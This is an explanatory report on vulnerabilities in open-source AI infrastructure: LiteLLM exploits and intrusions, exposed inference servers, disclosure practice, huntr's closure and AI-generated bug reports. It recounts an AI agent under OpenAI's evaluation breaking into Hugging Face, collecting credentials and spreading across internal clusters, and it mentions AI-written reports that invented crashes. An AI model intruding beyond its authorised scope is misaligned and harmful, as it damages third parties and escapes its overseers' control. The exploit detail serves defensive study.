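LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through a common standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). It starts some of these tools as programs on its own machine, and it let users test a tool's settings. In CVE-2026-42271, an attacker could use this test to make LiteLLM run any command. The attacker needed only an API key with few privileges, according to CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*. The flaw affects versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6.

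A second flaw (CVE-2026-48710) removed the need for a key. LiteLLM is built on Starlette, an open-source framework for web servers, which did not properly validate the Host header. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that an attacker could use this to get past LiteLLM's login.

CybelAngel scores the Starlette flaw 6.5 and its combination with the LiteLLM flaw 10. As with Triton, a team that patched by individual score might have postponed fixing the flaw that let attackers bypass the login. Updating only Starlette would fix the bypass, but anyone with a key could still run commands, so LiteLLM needs to be updated too.

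### The attack on a LiteLLM gateway

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the exposed gateway. It calls the evidence "consistent with" the two flaws, but this does not prove that the attackers used them.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment, the values a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords. They picked out the provider keys, the master key and the database login, and sent them to their own server. They then downloaded a program disguised as Python, searched for other gangs' cryptocurrency miners, deleted the scheduled tasks that restarted those miners, and installed one of their own.

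Next, the attackers used the stolen login to open the gateway's database and copy its records of models and virtual keys. They also added their own login key to the machine so they could return.

Miners are often the most visible part of such an attack because they use a lot of computing power. Removing the miner and updating LiteLLM would not have stopped the attackers from using their own login or the provider keys. A company would have to shut the attackers out first, then replace the database password and every key the gateway held.

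In another of Microsoft's cases, attackers changed the code of one installation of RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a company's documents. Whenever someone entered a new provider key, the changed code sent the attackers a copy. A team that replaced its keys before finding this change would have given them the new ones.

Microsoft does not attribute the RAGFlow intrusion to a particular flaw. The attackers made the server fetch an outside address, much as the LMDeploy attacker tried to do, several days before they ran any code. An administrator who noticed that connection would have had time to act.

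Microsoft's third case involved Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows. Like Ray, Kestra runs commands by design, so bypassing its login was enough to take it over. Microsoft attributes the break-in to CVE-2026-49869, a flaw in the login. The attackers installed a miner and read settings, which can include passwords, from other containers on the machine.

Three intrusions are too few to show how common such attacks are, but other evidence indicates that attackers have targeted LiteLLM more than once. Wiz's decoy servers recorded attackers using CVE-2026-42271 to install a miner, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The attackers then deleted the miner's folder, which left less evidence on the disk, but the miner kept running.

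Wiz also saw attackers probing a different flaw in LiteLLM's login. The gateway could pass a user's login token to an outside service, and a mistake in that feature let requests with any token reach the connected tools, even without a valid LiteLLM key. Some attackers sent single-character tokens.

LiteLLM had already had an SQL injection flaw in April, CVE-2026-42208, which let text from a request become part of a database command. Attackers were using it within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), which gives it a score of 9.3.

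### A dataset that opened other files

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and its servers open uploaded files to process them. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into those servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the intruder was a system of its own models, which it was evaluating for hacking ability (Fortune, 2026).

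Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, described two ways of running code. Its fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrected this. One of the two only read files, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

That one used HDF5, a format for storing large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can point to another file on the disk instead of containing all its own data. The uploaded files pointed to files on Hugging Face's server, and the server returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. The returned data included the server's source code and its environment, with passwords and access tokens.

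The other was a template injection. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Jinja2, a popular template tool for Python, evaluates expressions placed in those gaps. Hugging Face's loader treated part of the dataset's configuration as a template, so an expression written by the intruder ran on the server.

From there, the intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder also got into the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code. This could have affected many other companies, because they automatically install Transformers and other libraries that Hugging Face publishes. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found no tampering with them, and no changes to public models or datasets. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, apparently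 related to hacking tests.

### Were the open-source libraries at fault?

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, says the file reading was "not an HDF5 vulnerability". According to its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the format has let files point to outside data since version 1.0.0, and the library reads that data with the permissions of the program running it. Hugging Face ran the library on strangers' files in a process that could read secrets. On this account, the mistake was Hugging Face's. Heber (2026), in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, notes that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software and that the fix needed no update to HDF5.

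This resembles Anyscale's early defence of Ray, but Heber, the HDF Group's executive director, accepts that "working as designed" doesn't settle the issue. Heber wants a mode for untrusted files that blocks outside references by default. This would help because few programmers expect a data file to open other files.

The source of the template injection is less clear. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) traces it to fsspec, an open-source library that lets Python programs read files from many kinds of storage. This secondary account is weaker evidence than Hugging Face's own, but it fits with filesystem-spec's *Changelog*, which shows that fsspec stopped processing templates in one type of file by default in version 2026.6.0. The changelog does not connect the change to Hugging Face, and the version number suggests that the change came before the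 intrusion.

If Callahan is right, an update might have blocked the template injection, depending on which version Hugging Face was using and whether its loader turned templates back on. The update would not have blocked the HDF5 files. In both cases, Hugging Face was responsible for opening strangers' files on a server with access to valuable credentials, but the libraries' defaults made that mistake easy.

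Hugging Face closed both routes, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even at weekends.

### How many AI servers are exposed?

In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) open to the internet. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP login. Mysterium sells private internet connections, so it gains from publicity about exposed systems. That is no reason to dismiss the count, but the 2% may understate how many endpoints are protected. A server may show a public front page and still require a key for anything important, and a scan that tests only the front page would count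 it as open.

Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, tested more directly whether servers required a login. It sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers running Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, and 31% answered. Some of the other 69% may have been too slow or out of order rather than protected by a login. Cisco had found 18% of exposed servers open in a similar way in September 2025, though the two companies may have sampled different servers.

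Ollama servers are left exposed partly because Ollama's developers have repeatedly declined to add a login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) quotes their advice to put a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is making each request. This works if administrators do it, but someone who installs Ollama to try it out may never read the advice.

The total number of exposed servers is even less certain. The scanning company Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. But a month after that earlier count, Oligo reported 200,000 or more for Ray alone, so the two companies must have looked for different programs or counted differently.

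Intruder found servers through public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption (The Hacker News, 2026), a method that misses any server without a certificate. Together, these counts show that many AI servers are exposed and that a large share of those tested let strangers in. They don't support a precise total, and growth measured by one company can't be checked against another's figures.

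### How long a team has to patch

Attacks on the LMDeploy and LiteLLM database flaws began within hours or a few days of publication. Hugging Face had no time to patch, because the intruder found a way in that the company didn't know about. The same was true of the MONAI Label servers.

These cases probably make attacks look faster than they usually are, because security companies publish reports about decoys that attackers found within hours, but rarely about decoys that went a month without an attack. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how soon an average LMDeploy server would have first been attacked.

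A team with an exposed server still can't rely on the average, because one early attacker can steal its keys. Monthly updates are too slow for such a server, but updating within 12 hours is unrealistic for many teams, especially if the advisory arrives at night or a restart would interrupt a long job. They can usually disable the vulnerable feature sooner than they can install and test a new version. For LMDeploy, that meant turning off image requests or removing image URLs before they reached the server.

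Teams can also gain time by following notices from the projects they use. In LMDeploy's case, this would have given them three more days.

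## Reporting and fixing flaws: the huntr bounty programme and its end

Outside researchers found most of the flaws described so far. Many of them reported their findings through huntr, a website that until June 2026 paid for reports of flaws in open-source AI software.

### From a private report to a public notice

Coordinated disclosure usually has five stages:

1. The finder privately sends a description of the flaw, often with a demonstration, to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code.
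2. The maintainers reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or intended behaviour.
3. They change the code, test the change and prepare a new version.
4. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE number.
5. The maintainers release the new version and publish an advisory. The finder may add a fuller technical account.

Keeping the early stages private is harder for open-source projects, because anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the public code. CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, therefore advises maintainers to add a tested fix quickly and announce it at the same time. MONAI Label's fix and announcement were about a month apart.

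The CVE programme lets many organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign numbers within an agreed scope. NVIDIA numbers the flaws in its own products, while VulnCheck can number flaws in other people's software. Huntr was the fifth-largest of these authorities in 2022, according to Protect AI. An authority doesn't always need the maintainers' agreement to assign a number. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-10813* shows that VulDB, an independent vulnerability database, issued one for a minor LMCache flaw. Not requiring agreement stops a vendor from keeping a real flaw out of the records, but it also leads to disputes like the one over Ray.

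Finders set deadlines because some vendors never reply. Trail of Bits' *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024) describes a flaw one of its engineers found in a tool for storing secrets in phone apps. An employee of the vendor, Expo, answered within a day and promised to pass the report on. Trail of Bits sent two reminders over the following year and heard nothing more.

Disclosure policies commonly set a 90-day limit on keeping a reported flaw private. OpenSSF's model policy for open-source software, the *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, sets 90 days as the maximum and gives maintainers 21 days to respond. Trail of Bits may allow another 14 days if a fix is nearly ready. If the fix arrives within the 90 days, the company waits a further 30 before publishing details, to give users time to upgrade. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, according to *SoK* (2026),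 a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research.

These limits are conventions and have little to do with how long a repair takes. Adding a missing check to one function may take an afternoon, but SGLang's developers were still replacing pickle eight months after Oligo's report.

### Triton, MLflow and LMCache compared

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed version available | Published |
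|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, Wiz's chain | 15 May 2025 | 4 August 2025 | August 2025 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2033 | 31 July 2025 | Before publication | 13 February 2026 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Unclear | By 16 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

NVIDIA took 81 days to release a fix for Triton, which is within all the limits above. The company is rich and has its own security staff, so its response time is weak evidence of how quickly a volunteer project could fix a flaw.

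MLflow's much longer figure of 197 days covers a different period, from the report to the publication of the advisory. That is 77 days more than the Zero Day Initiative normally allows. The Zero Day Initiative does not say when the fix came out, so some of the 197 days may have been time for users to upgrade before the advisory appeared. However, attackers could also study the fix in the public code.

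JFrog published the LMCache flaw while the newest stable version was still vulnerable. The Hacker News does not say when JFrog first told the developers, so it is unclear how long they had to respond. Nine days after JFrog published the flaw, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a page on a threat-tracking site, listed version 0.5.6 as the fix. This version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. Its container images no longer run as root, and its example configurations accept connections only from the local machine.

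JFrog's publication may have forced the developers to act, but they were already testing 0.5.6 at the time. The test versions still had the flaw, so the developers either finished the repair in the next nine days or had been preparing it separately.

On 6 October, in the same week, a GitHub user posted six more security reports in LMCache's public issue list, where attackers could read them as soon as the developers could. The reports probably cover the four other flaws that vuln.today dates to the next day, since the descriptions overlap. The private stages of reporting seem not to have happened for these flaws.

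### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

The best reason to publish early is that users may be able to protect themselves. JFrog's announcement gave LMCache administrators a reason to close the port to outside machines, which they could do without waiting for new code.

Keeping quiet about a flaw also relies on nobody else finding it, and several teams found the one in Triton. A deadline with no consequences would have little effect on a vendor like Expo. GitHub advises finders not to publish before a fix exists, but considers publishing acceptable after some time if they have tried to contact the maintainers.

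The case against is that attackers read advisories too, and some act faster than most users, as the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy showed. Workarounds don't help everyone either, because closing LMCache's port, for example, also stops other machines from sharing the cache.

Publication can also be hard on volunteers. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, surveyed and interviewed maintainers who had handled bounty reports. The maintainers ranked private reporting as the greatest benefit and pressure to review reports quickly as the second-worst difficulty. Two of the 17 people interviewed said they had felt threatened. Another said that attack steps were published on the same day as the patch, just before the Christmas holidays.

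Whether to publish an advisory before a fix exists depends largely on how much it would help users and how much it would help attackers. In June 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) described an unpatched flaw in LMDeploy, which had hard-coded its remote-code setting to "true" in several places. An attacker still had to persuade somebody to load a malicious model, and users could protect themselves by loading only models they trusted, so publishing early probably helped users more than attackers. Waiting a few more weeks may be safer when anyone can exploit a flaw over the internet and users have no feature they can turn off to protect themselves, provided that the developers are working on a fix. Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret does little to protect users.

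### Huntr's rules and results

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 to pay for reports of flaws in all kinds of open-source software. Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023, and the programme stopped supporting projects outside AI. It offered up to ten times the usual reward for flaws that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data.

Huntr also paid maintainers who wrote fixes, which mattered because few open-source projects can afford a bounty programme. Of the 90 maintainers who ranked the benefits and difficulties for Ayala and colleagues, 60 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding, and 62 had no background in security.

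Only the finder, the maintainers and huntr's staff could see a new report. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* say that the staff would judge the report themselves within 45 days if the maintainers did not respond. After 90 days, the report and any CVE joined a queue for publication, though maintainers could ask for more time. Huntr usually accepted a maintainer's decision that a flaw did not deserve a CVE, but could overrule it if many users were at serious risk.

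The staff had to limit which reports they accepted, but some of their choices are debatable, such as closing Bearchell's reports about Ray. Their guidelines also say that huntr would probably treat "blind or otherwise limited" server-side request forgeries as merely informative. Such a flaw can still help an attacker map a private network, as the LMDeploy case showed.

Huntr's researchers nevertheless reported serious flaws, including the two MLflow flaws of November 2023 that received the maximum severity score. A 2024 Protect AI report covered 32 flaws, a dozen of them critical, according to SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools*. Two were in Qdrant, a database often used with language models, and let attackers overwrite files on the server. Protect AI listed another 20 flaws that July, four of them critical. The company said it had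 told the maintainers about every flaw in both reports at least 45 days before publication.

Protect AI marked all 20 July flaws as fixed, which was not typical. Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 huntr reports on AI and other software for *Poster*, a short paper with preliminary results. Among the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after publication, compared with 0.3% for the other software.

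Ayala and Garcia take this gap as a sign that AI flaws are harder to repair. I doubt the comparison can support that conclusion.

The reports on other software date from before Protect AI's changes. At that time, huntr may have left many unfixed flaws private, so they never entered the data. After the purchase, huntr wanted to be able to publish flaws when a maintainer didn't respond. A change in what huntr published could explain much of the gap.

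The 49.5% figure does show that publication without a fix was common. The average review took 85.7 days, close to the 90-day limit, so the deadline may have ended many reviews. Of the AI flaws with a CVE number, 44.4% were missing from NVD, partly because of a backlog there, so a security tool that relied on NVD would not have warned users about them.

### Why huntr stopped

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, bought huntr in July 2025. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the existing reports on 31 July. Huntr now runs competitions in which researchers attack AI systems that it controls.

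Huntr says a major reason for ending the bounty programme was to relieve maintainers of the "heavy burden" of sorting through reports. The Apache Software Foundation's undated notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, is independent evidence of that burden. The foundation no longer accepts reports from huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". It told huntr about the problem and received no response.

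The change also suits huntr's owner. Huntr says the acquisition will help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks security product, and competitions against AI systems are more useful for that than flaws in other projects' file-handling code. Closing the programme may not reduce maintainers' work, because finders can still write to them directly and huntr's staff no longer filter the reports first.

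Huntr promised to process as many waiting reports as it could by 31 July. It said it would keep the rest "strictly private" and pay no bounties for them. Some flaws may therefore be known to their finders but never fixed. Maintainers could still read their projects' reports on the site until 30 August, and finders could send them the same information another way, but had less reason to do so without the chance of a bounty. Huntr has not said how many reports were left.

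Huntr kept open its programme for flaws in model files. *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offers up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickles and up to $3,000 for other formats. Huntr aims to review reports within 45 days but does not promise a CVE or a publication date, so users may not learn of a flaw even after huntr has paid for it.

### When AI writes the reports

A language model can produce a convincing vulnerability report in minutes, whether or not the flaw exists. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty programme, which covered software such as the Go programming language. Google blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It calls the freeze a pause and has promised an update in early 2027. A separate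 programme still pays people who improve the security of Google's open-source projects.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had the same problem earlier. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, shows an example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented record of a crash. Curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

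The worthless reports then almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the reports since March had been better than before and had arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. By May, more than one was arriving each day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026), and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

A good report can take maintainers more work than a bad one, because they can't dismiss it quickly. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. Few reports include a fix, and several people often report the same flaw because they use the same tools.

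Many of the reports also describe real bugs that pose no security risk. According to Stenberg (2026), these made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year. In one batch of 45 AI findings, the team confirmed about five vulnerabilities and classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one included a suggested change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

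In his slides, Stenberg quotes a cost example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, nearly a year's work for one engineer. Contrast put the cost of that review at $128,000, which is about 400 times the cost of the scan and doesn't include fixing anything.

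The extra reports do make software safer when maintainers can keep up. The curl team scheduled fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in its 14 October release (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). It brought the release forward by a few weeks because one vulnerability was serious.

Better AI tools partly explain why curl's reports improved, but Google's reporters had access to those tools too, and their reports were still mostly invalid. Payment may also have played a part. Curl's reports improved after it stopped paying, and Apache, which pays no bounties, found the reports from huntr sloppier than those sent to it directly. The maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues had also ranked hunters' focus on money or CVEs as their worst difficulty. None of this is a controlled test, and curl may not be a good guide for smaller projects. It is famous enough to attract skilled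 researchers without paying them, which a little-known inference server may not be able to do.

Maintainers already seem to treat bug reports differently when AI is involved. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers followed up less on bugs discovered by AI but did more to check reports that AI had only assisted with. *SoK* found that most flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed.

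The same review reports more encouraging results for Google's Chrome browser, which has a large paid team. Chrome's median time to fix an outside report was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was between 16 and 26 days. AI findings can lead to quick repairs if a project has enough people to handle them.

GitHub and Microsoft tried checking more AI findings themselves before contacting maintainers. In a pilot, they reduced thousands of findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. Each project still received an average of 16.5 reports, all of which needed fixes.

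### Where to report a flaw now

Huntr advised the projects it was leaving to use GitHub Security Advisories, which let maintainers receive private reports, prepare a fix and publish a notice. vLLM used GitHub to publish its advisory for CVE-2026-105756, a crash it fixed in September 2026. Someone who finds a flaw can look first on GitHub for a private reporting form, but maintainers have to turn private reporting on. Expo had not done so when Trail of Bits found a flaw in its software, so Trail of Bits had only a single email address to report it to.

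Someone who finds a flaw in MLflow should check the current security policy in the project's code repository, because older instructions may still point to huntr. They may also be able to report it through the Zero Day Initiative, which handled both of MLflow's recent code-execution flaws. If a project doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the developers and eventually warn the public, as it did with SGLang.

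In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched bounty platforms, the web and company websites for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel for 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a formal programme without payment, and the remaining 8% gave only an email address or similar contact.

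Among companies that provide models, 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms, the group closest to the software discussed here. The companies came from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the study doesn't cover volunteer projects. Piao and colleagues may also have missed a few channels, and two of the 96 companies may have closed down. Even so, someone who finds a flaw in one of these platforms will often first have to work out whom to tell.

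## How common each kind of flaw is and which defences would have worked

Published advisories are also the main evidence for how common each kind of flaw is. Two recent studies counted flaws already reported, and a third searched two inference servers for new ones. Each study found a different kind of flaw to be the most common, largely because they looked in different places.

### 295 advisories on GitHub

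*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. A search for words such as "llm", "openai" and "vllm" found 295, and the paper counts their CWE labels. Code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code, was the most common label and appeared 24 times. Unsafe deserialization appeared 22 times, as did command injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a command to the operating system.

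Command injection may be the most common flaw when both of its labels in the CWE catalogue are counted. The narrower label appeared 19 times, and together the two cover 41 advisories, or fewer if some carry both.

The mix of flaws in open-source AI infrastructure differs from that in open-source software generally. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts the labels on all of GitHub's 2025 advisories. The most common label is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers.

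| Weakness | Language-model advisories | All 2025 advisories | Per 100 cross-site scripting, language models | Per 100 cross-site scripting, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 672 | 100 | 100 |
| Code injection | 24 | 119 | 126 | 18 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | 134 | 116 | 20 |
| Path traversal | 18 | 214 | 95 | 32 |

Flaws that can let an attacker run code therefore make up a larger share of the language-model list. One likely reason is that much of this software is designed to run code or load stored objects, while much other open-source software builds web pages.

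Shifat and colleagues found no coding mistake unique to language models. This fits the cases described earlier, but their method was unlikely to find one because the CWE catalogue lists known types of mistake. The researchers read 100 of the advisories closely and judged that 18 involved prompt injection, in which text given to a model manipulates what it does. The coding mistake was usually an old one, such as passing unchecked text to the operating system, but the attacker's text reached the vulnerable code through a model.

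The search also picked up 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with language models, and it probably missed flaws in programs such as MLflow and Ray when the advisory contained none of the search words.

### The packages behind 52 models

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the 890 known vulnerabilities in 482 Python packages used by the code of 52 open language models. Denial of service was the most common type, with 262. Reading or writing outside a block of memory accounted for 62, path traversal for 29, and running an attacker's code for 29.

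Of the 33 models whose developers listed the package versions they needed, 25 (76%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. This figure overstates the danger because a model's code may never use the faulty part of a package, and a developer who asks for "version 4 or later" allows old vulnerable versions but will normally get the newest one.

The totals also depend heavily on a few packages. TensorFlow (a machine-learning library), Django (a toolkit for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) accounted for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities. The yearly count peaked at 239 in 2021, and 200 of those were in TensorFlow.

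### Fuzzing two inference servers

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers send malformed data. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, instead sent valid requests to vLLM and SGLang and varied their timing, because requests that overlap share the server's memory and processors. Their tool works in four steps:

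1. It generates a timed series of requests, some of which it cancels partway.
2. It sends them to the server and records delays, errors and use of the KV cache.
3. It keeps any series that strained the server, changes the timing or content, and tries again.
4. It replays suspicious cases under controlled conditions. If an answer has changed, it checks whether the model had two almost equally likely choices at the first point of difference. A near tie can go either way by chance, so the tool ignores it.

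In eight hours of testing on each server with a small model, the researchers found 15 potential vulnerabilities. The servers' developers confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. Seven of the ten let one request disturb another's stored data. In one test, a model had correctly given 87 as the answer to a sum, but it gave 63 in all ten trials when a particular request from an attacker ran at the same time. The server reported no error. The attacker could not control what the wrong answer would be, since three unrelated prompts all produced the same corrupted output.

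Another flaw let a single client, sending one request at a time, bring vLLM almost to a halt for everyone else. Other users normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. During a 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first piece, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds.

None of the flaws gave an attacker control of a server, but the tool sent only documented requests and looked for wrong answers, delays and crashes, so this doesn't show that takeovers are rare. The tool would have missed a pickle socket on an internal port, for example. The findings do suggest that advisories have undercounted faults in shared caches, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* now lists several more such faults from 2026.

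### Advisory counts show where people looked

TensorFlow's 2021 peak reflects how thoroughly two teams, at the Chinese companies Baidu and Qihoo 360, searched it for flaws. Long runs of consecutive entries in TensorFlow's own list of advisories credit these teams. The flaws they found were real, but a library searched less thoroughly would have had fewer reported flaws even if it were no safer.

The mix of flaws found depends on the checking tool as well as the code being checked. Siddiq and colleagues ran two automatic code checkers, Semgrep and Bandit, on the Python files in model repositories. Unsafe deserialization made up roughly 50–75% of Semgrep's findings. Poor error handling made up more than 75% of Bandit's findings on four of the five sites, and deserialization was a tiny share on most of them.

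Some flaws never enter the counts. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the developers of Keras, a library for building neural networks, had fixed problems with its safe-loading setting without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable, because the number of published records can rise without software getting worse. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly number. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of the year's rise in CVEs to organisations adding old records.

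The number of advisories is a poor guide to the number of attacks. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports research in which attackers had used 1.3% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities, the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. An administrator deciding what to protect first will therefore learn more from how attackers got in, or could have got in, than from a ranking of CWE labels.

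### Eight defences applied to the cases

The table shows whether each defence would have prevented the harm (P), limited it (L) or done nothing (–). The entries are judgements that assume an attacker with no account and no foothold inside the company, and an administrator who applied the defence properly. "Fast patching" means updating within three days of a fix. A sandboxed parser is file-reading code that runs in a process without access to keys, other files or the network.

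| Case | Private network | Login on by default | Data-only formats | Checking resolved paths | Few privileges | Sandboxed parser | Fast patching | Offline backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, open job submission | P | P | – | – | L | – | – | – |
| Ray, through a web page | – | P | – | – | L | – | P | – |
| MLflow, file paths | P | P | – | P | L | – | L | L |
| Pickled messages between processes | L | L | P | – | L | L | L | – |
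| Triton, shared memory | L | P | – | – | L | – | P | – |
| vLLM, malicious video | L | – | – | – | L | P | P | – |
| llama.cpp, RPC server | P | P | – | – | L | L | P | – |
| Malicious models | – | – | L | – | L | L | L | – |
| LMDeploy, image addresses | L | P | – | – | L | – | P | – |
| LiteLLM gateway | P | – | – | – | L | – | P | – |
| Hugging Face, malicious dataset | – | – | P | L | L | P | – | – |

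**A private network** gets an L for Triton, vLLM and LMDeploy because a company can keep an inference server private if only its staff use it, but not if it serves customers. It also gets an L for pickled messages because LMDeploy's server connected out to the attacker.

A login would not have protected against vLLM's video flaw, because the server handled the request before checking the key. LiteLLM had a login, but attackers could get past it. On Hugging Face, anyone can open an account, including an attacker. The P entries assume that the login works, which is optimistic. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), for example, describes a way around vLLM's API key that existed from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. For pickled messages, the login would be a shared key like TensorRT-LLM's, which doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over one machine from attacking the others.

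**Data-only formats.** A video already contains only data, so this defence would not stop a decoder from miscalculating where to write it. The Hugging Face entry is a P because one route relied on a link to another file and the other on a template, both of which go beyond plain data. Ordinary HDF5 would not qualify as data-only in this strict sense. For malicious models, the format blocks attacks through the weights but not through the Python files beside them.

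**Checking resolved paths** would have caught the dataset that pointed to files elsewhere on Hugging Face's server, but not the template. It prevents the MLflow flaws only if it runs inside the functions that write and delete files.

**Few privileges.** This column has an L in every row and no P because an intruder still gets whatever privileges the server needs, as with Triton.

**Sandboxing the parser** would have helped little in Triton, which already ran the model in a separate process, because the attack went through the memory that the two processes shared. It would also have helped little in LMDeploy, where the harm came from downloading the picture, before any parser saw it. It would help much more with vLLM's video decoder, which needs only a video as input and returns only pictures. The process that reads pickled messages usually also runs the model, so much of what an attacker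 wants would be inside the sandbox.

**Fast patching.** For two years, Ray had no login feature for users to install. The intruder at Hugging Face got in by an unknown route. MLflow is rated L because the deletion flaw came back after its first fix. LiteLLM's P rating assumes that the attackers used the two known flaws.

Three days is also much faster than most teams manage. In the models that Liu, Hu and colleagues studied, developers who updated a vulnerable package took a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out. Only nine of the 52 projects had made security changes that the researchers could identify. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix to install at the time.

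**Offline backups** have only one entry because the harm in these cases was mostly theft or misuse rather than data loss. Anyone who takes over a server can usually delete its files too, so backups are worth having for all of these programs.

### Is a private network enough?

Developers have often answered reports of missing logins by telling administrators to use a private network. vLLM's security guide still relies on this for traffic between machines, which it calls "insecure by default". A private network would have kept out the ShadowRay attackers, who needed only an open port. However, attackers can get past a private network in at least three ways.

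An employee's browser can give attackers a route into the network because it sits inside the network and runs scripts from strangers' websites. This is how a web page could submit a job to Ray on a laptop. A careless server setting can open a similar route without DNS rebinding. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, includes a complaint about a "wildcard" sharing rule in the search assistant Danswer. Such a rule lets any website read the server's replies through a visitor's browser. It is hard to know how common browser attacks are, because a CWE label records the mistake in the code, not the attacker's route.

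A malicious model file can also get past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections, because an employee downloads the file and loads it inside the network. If the firewall also blocks outgoing connections, the attacker's code may be unable to send out stolen data or download more software, but it can still damage files and attack neighbouring machines.

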